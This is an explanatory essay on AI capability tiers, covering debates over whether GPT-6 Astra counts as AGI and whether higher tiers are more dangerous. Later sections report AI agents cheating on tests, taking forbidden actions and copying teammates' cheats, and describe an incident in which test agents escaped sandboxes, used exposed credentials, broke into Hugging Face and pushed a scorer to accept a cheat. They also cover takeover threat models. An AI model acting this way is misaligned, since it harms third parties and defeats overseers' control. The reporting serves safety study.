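More recent experiments have found smaller effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 815 participants seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The humanlike wording had little or no immediate effect on people's views about losing control of AI, losing jobs to it or testing it for safety. A separate group of 97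 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* found that the choice between those two adjectives made no significant difference to how people assigned blame in stories about cars.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Langer and colleagues, who gave people a single term or a few sentences, suggest that a label matters most when people have little other information. Hou's participants had several pages of facts, and by 2026 many would already have had opinions about AI. A tier name in a headline probably influences readers more than the same name in a long report. Hou and colleagues caution that their experiment can't rule out a gradual effect from years of seeing such language. None of these studies compared "narrow AI" with "AGI", so they don't show how those two labels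 affect support for safety rules.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

The line between narrow and general AI also helped divide people who worry about AI. In the 2010s nearly everyone considered existing systems narrow, so the harms of narrow AI were the ones people could already see, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and self-driving car crashes. The feared harms of general AI, including a superintelligence that escapes human control, were all in the future. The tiers therefore also roughly sorted harms by when people expected them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, describe how researchers came to speak of "near-term" and "long-term" issues, and the two camps that worked on them.

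The camps were sometimes hostile to each other. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a Microsoft researcher, who called the focus on superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some on the other side thought those problems were tiny compared with the possible end of humanity.

There are good reasons for some division of labour. Someone investigating biased hiring software can examine real decisions and help people now, while someone studying superintelligence must rely on more speculative arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that these aims are in tension, because the most extreme risks tend to be the least certain. People also disagree about whether they owe more to those alive today or to future generations, and learning more about AI may not settle that. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, defended postponing work on the risks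 of advanced AI by comparing them to overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody could usefully work on before landing there.

Ng's argument is weaker now than it was in 2015, because researchers can run experiments on models that deceive people or break into networks instead of studying such behaviour only in theory.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split a mistake. They argue that today's policies, research and working relationships could strongly affect how later, more powerful systems turn out. For instance, an agency that learns to inspect hiring software would already have staff and legal powers when it needed to inspect something more dangerous. The two authors add that people working on present harms could benefit from the other camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

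Prunkl and Whittlestone think the terms "near-term" and "long-term" cause trouble because they mix up four separate things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain those effects are and how extreme they could be. The table applies these distinctions to four examples.

| Issue | AI involved | Timing of effects | Certainty | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Current | Now | High | Many job applicants |
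| Lasting change in privacy norms | Current | Over decades | Low | Whole societies |
| Cyberattack on hospitals by an AI agent | Current | Now | Moderate | Thousands of deaths |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Much more advanced | Later, perhaps permanent | Low | Everyone |

The hiring software is a typical near-term issue, and the takeover is a typical long-term one. The other two cases fit neither category. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases, especially the lasting effects of AI that already exists. The cyberattack is a newer kind of problem because it combines current technology with the severe harm that people used to associate with AGI. Anyone who waits until a system is labelled "general" to prepare for severe harm could therefore start too late.

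The two labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, and used it against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet. They recommend that researchers state which kind of AI and which effects they mean, and explain why they consider them important.

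Some disagreements will remain even then. *Bridging the gap* proposes that the two camps seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for supporting the same measure without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. Both might support a law that makes companies report serious AI incidents. One camp could use the reports to find unfair loan decisions, while the other could look for agents that had escaped their test environments.

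## Can people agree on the tier of a given system?

Within about a week in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's developer, the head of the company that made its chips, outside testers and several critics gave differing opinions on whether it was an AGI. They had much the same public evidence, so Astra is a good test of whether people can agree on a tier.

### What the companies claimed

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman thought "we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept"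 and said it no longer triggered anything in a contract (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Brockman was also vague about which model had reached AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, he said that either Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment that everyone would recognise. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), Brockman now thinks it came in bits and pieces.

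Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He still said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, but that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, was less hesitant and posted on September 6 that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, about earlier models, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to be worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang qualified his answer by saying, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." His September post didn't mention the $1 billion test, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

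*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence for the September claims. OpenAI was much more careful that same week about Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks, which has a published definition that outsiders can compare with test results.

### One model with two scores

The most striking evidence for Brockman's view came from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles. The player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and has to explore it, work out the goal, learn how it responds and plan a way to win. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

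A model plays by answering a long series of requests, and the harness determines what it keeps from earlier ones. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

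| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra does nearly as well without extra reasoning as with the maximum. With the standard harness, its score depends heavily on the reasoning setting, and even its best score is far below those with the adapter. This suggests Astra can work out the games but loses part of what it has learned when it has to rely on its own notes.

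Either score is defensible. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But human players remember more than their notes from one move to the next, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people played under.

A near-perfect score is also weaker evidence of a model's capability if a good enough harness can produce one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools. Anyone who takes Astra's 99.9% as proof of AGI would have to consider Opus 5 with those additions an AGI too.

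Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A program that tried random moves until something worked would not get this result. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to win.

Even so, ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

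### Tests met, missed and never run

On September 10, the AGI Society, which promotes research on AGI, assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests and found that none was generally accepted. For two of the oldest, it used evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results from Astra. These were Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something that its designers can't explain. The list also includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, which Astra couldn't attempt without a robot because it involves making coffee in an unfamiliar house.

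Astra's results on ordinary benchmarks were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI had also just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several systems did.

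The most demanding test on the list comes from a December 2024 bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they divide the tasks by how many people could do them.

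| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

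When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten, according to his post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. An unsigned summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he then credited Astra with one or two. Both counts are far short of eight, but Marcus is a party to the bet, and a panel of judges will decide it.

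Some of Astra's results resemble tasks in the bet but don't establish whether it can do them. ARC-AGI-3 requires learning new games, but those games are small and turn-based, while the bet covers nearly any video game. Checking the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the mathematics task, but the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different fields.

The pass mark of eight also makes this test much harder than it first appears. A system that did everything except the prize-level books, screenplays and discoveries would have seven successes and fail, so passing requires at least one achievement that hardly any person could match. Marcus and Brundage describe eight successes as strong evidence of generality, but a system with fewer could still be general. Failing their test is weak evidence against AGI if AGI means the abilities of an ordinary educated adult.

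Two Australian researchers criticised Brockman's claim on other grounds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He expected to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Such failures would disprove a claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not a claim that it matches them at most things.

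Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's definitions. The company has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She didn't believe that Astra was an AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it by. But without such a definition, the claim that Astra is not an AGI has no firm basis either.

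### Judging Astra by three definitions

Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must do better than people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has a benchmark of such work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic noted. The Remote Labor Index, an outside measure, is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In July 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

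In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of about 21% for Astra and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. An independent run would be more convincing because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Anthropic gave its own Claude Opus 5.5 about the same score as Astra. On this evidence, Astra fails at nearly four out of five projects and does not meet OpenAI's definition. The best score had risen from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months, so this verdict on AI in general could change soon.

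A score above 50% would not settle the matter either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of this kind, including the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. They found that the tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained, so a system could do well on them without being able to do a whole job. The meaning of "most" work also depends on which jobs are counted. If work done at a computer accounted for 40% of wages and an AI outperformed people at all of it, the AI would still fall short of most economically valuable work under a definition that includes nursing and building. Johnson objects similarly to "valuable", because what people get paid for depends on wages, laws and customs as well as on difficulty.

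Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI gives a less definite answer. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, but the scheme has no fixed list of tasks, so assessors have to rely on tests designed for other purposes. Astra probably qualifies if the tasks chosen are mainly mathematics and short technical problems, but it is still Emerging, like the ChatGPT of 2023, if they are mainly complete freelance projects. Morris and colleagues prefer tasks that people value in real life, which favours the lower rating, but freelance projects are only one part of mental work. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree by a level or more without either making a mistake.

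Astra does best under the third definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills. It learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people who completed them. But those games are a small sample of the skills a person can acquire, and the result depends on how efficiency is measured. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, though that price covers more than electricity. Counting actions also leaves out what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition takes into account. People bring years of experience to a new game too, and there is no agreed way to compare that experience with Astra's training.

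Astra also loses what it learns when the session ends, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes. A person who learns a game can usually still play it the next day. The evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that Astra learned this kind of game about as efficiently as people or better, as long as it could keep its reasoning while it played.

### Where the disagreement comes from

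Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Forrester, a consultancy, concluded that Astra is an AGI, using criteria it had written in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. The first of its four stages, "competent" AGI, only has to work well within a specific domain and under close supervision. By contrast, Google DeepMind's Competent AGI has to match skilled adults at most mental tasks. Astra could therefore be a competent AGI by Forrester's definition but not by Google DeepMind's, and more testing would not resolve the difference.

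Marcus can fairly be criticised for having two standards for AGI, since a system might meet one while failing the other. *A Definition of AGI*, which he helped to write, compares AI with a well-educated adult, but he now cites ten tasks that are harder in places. Forrester instead accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. That is less fair, because Marcus published the tasks in 2024, before *A Definition of AGI* and long before Astra.

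People also treat results from different conditions as if they were comparable. Forrester mentions the 62.7% score together with Astra's writing its own software libraries while it played, but according to ARC Prize, Astra wrote them with a third harness, which let it run code. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He gave the example of needing to supervise GPT-5.6, not Astra, for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

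Even the choice of column in a results table can affect which tier people assign to a system. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, Astra has a pass rate of 42.6% and a separate score of 73.1%. Someone could use the first number to argue that Astra can't yet do most of this work, and the second to argue that it can.

Test results also differ on how much changed when Astra arrived. Its standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Willison (2026) reported at the time that both models scored 61 on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, five points below a Claude model. ARC Prize has reason to call Astra a step change if ARC-AGI-3 is the better guide to general ability, but if the index is a good guide, it's hard to see why the AGI era should have begun with Astra.

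Another part of the dispute comes from missing tests and is the easiest to fix. OpenAI could publish a GDPval score, and the judges of the bet could try Astra on new films and novels. But Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good results on many benchmarks are not enough to show general intelligence, which should also prove flexible and reliable in actual use.

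Finally, many of those giving verdicts had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, although its shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh told Information Age that the term AGI is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which has to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Marcus has a bet and a long record as a sceptic to defend, and Forrester sells reports on the subject. These interests don't show that any of them is wrong, but they are a good reason to want someone else to run the tests.

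### Criteria for judging a claim

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for cases like this. It leaves open which definition of AGI is correct and asks whether a given definition could settle a public dispute. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones rates each definition low, partial or high on five questions:

- Is there a test whose outcome competent people would agree on?
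- Does the definition require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed before anyone sees the results?
- Is it clear whether the system has to act autonomously?
- Is the standard of comparison specific, such as the median adult or an expert in the field?
- Does the rule keep its meaning over time, so that nobody can change it after learning a result?

The ratings stay separate because a total would hide the reasons for them. A further audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. A writer's interest in the verdict doesn't disqualify a definition, but it makes outside checks more important.

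OpenAI's charter definition gets "partial" on all five questions. One could measure it in principle, for example, but it doesn't specify which occupations count or how good the work has to be. Aguilera Briones considers the charter's position on autonomy implied but unstated, although the charter does say "autonomous systems", so a second assessor might well have given a higher rating. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and acknowledges that others still need to try the procedure before anyone can know whether they would agree.

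Huang's criterion of a $1 billion company is fairly easy to test, since one could check a company's value. It is a poor measure of breadth, because a company can succeed by doing one thing well. His remark about "forever" also shows why the rule needs to be complete in advance, since a company might be worth $1 billion for only a day. Brockman's September claim can't be assessed with this procedure until he says which definition he is using.

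The procedure can't make people want the same thing from a definition. Aguilera Briones designed it for public verdicts, such as whether a contract's condition has come true, and accepts that other purposes call for other priorities. A definition meant to trigger safety precautions should allow some false alarms so that the precautions start early. An agency with that purpose could reasonably treat Astra as an AGI while a court, looking at the same results, decided that nobody had shown it was one.

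## Is a system in a higher tier more dangerous?

An agency that treats Astra as an AGI as a precaution assumes that a higher tier means more danger. A good argument for this is that a broader system can do more kinds of harm. Tax software can miscalculate someone's tax, but it can do little other harm. A system that plans well across many fields could combine knowledge of computers, money and people in a harmful way that its developers never thought to test.

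A more capable system may also be harder to correct. When a simple program does harm, people can usually switch it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, summarises two ideas about why this might not work with a more capable system. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals are independent, so greater ability doesn't bring better goals. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, a superintelligence would try to preserve itself and remove obstacles whatever its goal, since it can't reach that goal once it is switched off. Deep Blue couldn't act on this reason because it dealt only with chess. A system that understood its own situation could hide a problem from its operators, or copy itself to another computer before they acted.

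### What could go wrong at each level

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is, counting only those that would cause human extinction or end civilisation.

| Level | Meaning | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Strong in particular areas, unable to improve itself | An accident in critical infrastructure, a wrong command to a robot army, help with dangerous biotechnology |
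| Young AI | Slightly above human level and improving itself | The AI turns on its creators, escapes their control or gathers power in secret |
| Mature AI | Already in control of Earth | The AI pursues a badly chosen goal, fights another AI or breaks down |

"Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence" predicts that failures will become more likely and more serious as AI advances, with a peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power, and that the risk will then fall. On this account, danger rises with the tier except at the top. This is partly a result of how the paper defines its levels. A mature AI has already taken over, so everything that could go wrong during the takeover counts towards the level below. The paper leaves the relative probability of each catastrophe to later work, so its classification is better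 evidence of what could happen than of what will.

Ranking AI systems by ability leaves out some of what makes them dangerous. For example, a computer virus might have narrow AI that is just good enough to trick people and adapt to different machines. The damage would depend on how many machines it could reach and what those machines could do. The virus would therefore become more dangerous as people connected more robots and vehicles to the internet, even if its AI never improved.

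### What a takeover would require

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared language models with what an AI might need to take over the world. Baum avoided the terms AGI and superintelligence, because the question was about takeover and not about cognitive milestones. The comparison used six abilities: increasing its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology, and economically productive work. It also considered whether a system had dangerous goals. A simple formula combines them:

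*R* = *P*<sub>T</sub> × *P*<sub>K</sub>

Here *R* is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. *P*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the system can take over, which depends on the six abilities. *P*<sub>K</sub> is the probability that a system able to take over would do so and cause a catastrophe.

Baum found that the models of 2024 fell well short, especially in strategy. GPT-4 struggled even to write sentences that still make sense when their word order is reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob". Models could help human hackers and scientists but seemed unable to do such work alone.

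That part of the assessment is out of date. By the end of 2026, models had carried out attacks lasting many hours on a well-defended test network, and a group of agents had broken into a real company without anyone directing them to. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was also speeding up research considerably at one leading company. Nobody has shown that any model could take over the world, but *P*<sub>T</sub> is surely higher than it was in 2024. Baum had advised governments to prepare stricter measures in case warning signs appeared, and had specifically raised the concern that an AI might hack to escape its constraints.

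The formula also shows why ability alone doesn't determine the risk. Suppose a strong system has a 10% chance of being able to take over, and a 1% chance of doing so if it can. Its risk is 0.1%. A weaker system with a 2% chance of being able to and a 20% chance of doing so if it can has a risk of 0.4%, four times as high.

Defenders of the ranking could reply that the two factors tend to rise together. Baum considers a model that only matches patterns in text and has no awareness of the outside world. Such a model might never form the idea of gathering resources, but it probably couldn't take over either. If understanding the world makes both dangerous goals and dangerous actions possible, a higher tier raises both factors.

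### Harm from simple and narrow systems

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

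Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives an income of A$1,000 in each. The student now appears to have hidden A$13,000 and is told to repay benefits they were legally entitled to.

An Australian court later put the unlawful claims at more than A$1.7 billion, made against about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission reported that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

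The averaging program was very simple, and anyone who knew the benefit rules could have spotted the mistake. It did so much harm because the government applied it to so many people and largely left them to prove that they owed nothing. A more capable system might have done less harm in the same job, for example by checking whether the student had worked all year.

A narrow system can also be dangerous because of its one skill. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a model for designing drugs had proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The model couldn't hold a conversation or plan a crime, and someone would still have needed materials, equipment and skill to make any of the molecules. But an agency watching only for AGI would have had no reason to examine the model.

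Neither case refutes the argument from breadth, since an error in averaging incomes could not let a program escape human control. Both cases do show that a low tier is a poor reason to skip a safety check. A low-tier system may also need a different check. Turchin and Denkenberger think methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not suit narrow AI, which depends mainly on people. Robodebt, for example, needed a lawyer to review it before the first letters went out.

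### How often models cheat

A propensity to cheat is easier to measure than a propensity to take over the world. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average rate of cheating over 25 scenarios, as of December 2026, for each of 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating in this test as fooling the scoring system, undermining the purpose of a task or crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

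| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Grok and the two Claude models come from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, and the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

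A ranking by ability would not have predicted how these models compare on cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that got through the UK's simulated network fastest. The two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, cheated equally often, although Fable 5.2 succeeds on about twice as many freelance projects.

A low cheating rate, however, doesn't make GPT-6.2 Astra the safest model on the list. At 0.8%, it would cheat in 8,000 of a million runs, and a model that can break into networks could do more damage in one such run than a weaker model could. The test also covers only 25 scenarios, so the small gap between Astra and Sol is weak evidence of a real difference.

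Models from the same developer can differ a lot too. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also concludes that training methods substantially shape cheating, "not just raw capability". AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If more capable models are also better at hiding what they do, their true rates could be further above the measured ones, which would be a reason to trust the most capable models' good scores a little less.

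Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts with the ordinary instructions, and in 8.5% when the instructions included a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more when Kouremetis told them not to.

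Cheating can also change the tier a model appears to be in. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the models' hacking skill on these tasks and missed the cheating, which is the more worrying result.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking tasks. The models were supposed to run without internet access in sandboxes, enclosed environments that limit what a program can reach. Instead they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.

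The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. The company was still checking whether customers' data had been affected.

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the models had behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on any of the tasks, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

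OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that this effort was pointless. The agents had read about a strict check in the public version of the test, but OpenAI's own version didn't include it.

The agents' ability made this possible. They found previously unknown flaws, combined them and kept working for days, which a much weaker model probably couldn't have done. Most of the activity came from an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below OpenAI's Critical threshold. The agents were also more capable together than apart. They were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board, shared discoveries and divided the work. A rating of a single model would not have included this cooperation.

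The models' access made their escape possible. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through a shared service that did, and they used that service to get out. They also found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Better isolation would have forced them to find another route.

The agents had permission for only part of what they did. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI told them to attack software inside the test and reduced their tendency to refuse. It did not allow them to attack another company, and some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised this. However, OpenAI hadn't turned on the monitors it used for much of its other work. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

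After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Those additions don't change the model's weights, so any tier based on the model itself would stay the same even though the danger fell sharply.

The tasks also encouraged the behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI has since begun training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

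The agents influenced one another too. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it wasn't authorized to, but did so after another agent posted "GO". Others saw the message board and refused to take part, even though many of them were copies of the same model.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When they saw that the cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The experiments changed what agents saw, not how capable they were, so a tier would not have predicted these differences.

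The incident still gives some support to the argument that higher tiers are more dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by another of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. These agents left more than 17,000 recorded events for Hugging Face to study. A more capable group might leave fewer traces, or do more harm before anyone noticed.

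### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Most arguments for watching the top tier concern a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" view of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the usual story, a superintelligence with a bad goal gains control and humanity has no second chance. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

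Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" view, in which many smaller harms weaken the institutions that people depend on, until a shock that those institutions could once have survived causes a collapse. The harms include biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, and economic or political instability. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

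As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a society's ability to cope with a crisis starts at 100 points. AI-related harms remove five points a year, and repairs restore three. After 30 years, 40 points remain. A crisis that removes 40 points would have left the society with 60 at the start, but now leaves it with none. If repairs had restored five points a year, the society would have stayed at 100 and survived the crisis.

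No system in this example needs to be generally intelligent. The result depends on how much harm all the systems do together, how fast people repair it and how large the crisis is. Robodebt could be one of the harms, if it left people less willing to trust the government. A law that applied only to AGI would not cover any of this process.

The accumulative view is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of a society's resilience, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting a critical threshold to other work. Societies also repair a lot of damage, as Australia partly did when it stopped using Robodebt and repaid people. Supporting the view therefore requires evidence that harms are building up faster than societies repair them, not just a list of separate harms.

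Higher tiers can still matter, since more capable systems may do more damage or do it faster. Baum describes a gradual takeover in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI because it works well. Eventually they can't remove it without causing great suffering, and then they lose the ability to oversee it. That scenario requires fairly capable systems, but not a sudden leap by a single system.

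### Comparing the cases

Most of the differences between these cases come from what a system can do, what it tends to do, what it can access, and how many people are exposed if it goes wrong. The last two, like autonomy, depend largely on choices by developers and users.

| Case | Ability | Propensity | Access | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Simple arithmetic | Repeated the same error whenever income was uneven | Income records and a government's power to claim debts | About 433,000 |
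| Drug-design model | One dangerous skill | Followed its users' aims | A computer, with no means of making the molecules | None directly, but many if someone had made a poison |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Advanced hacking | High during the test, much lower with ChatGPT's settings | A route to the internet and exposed credentials | One company and possibly its customers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in public use | Advanced hacking, limited by safeguards | Cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs | Whatever users connect it to | Its users and people affected by their work |
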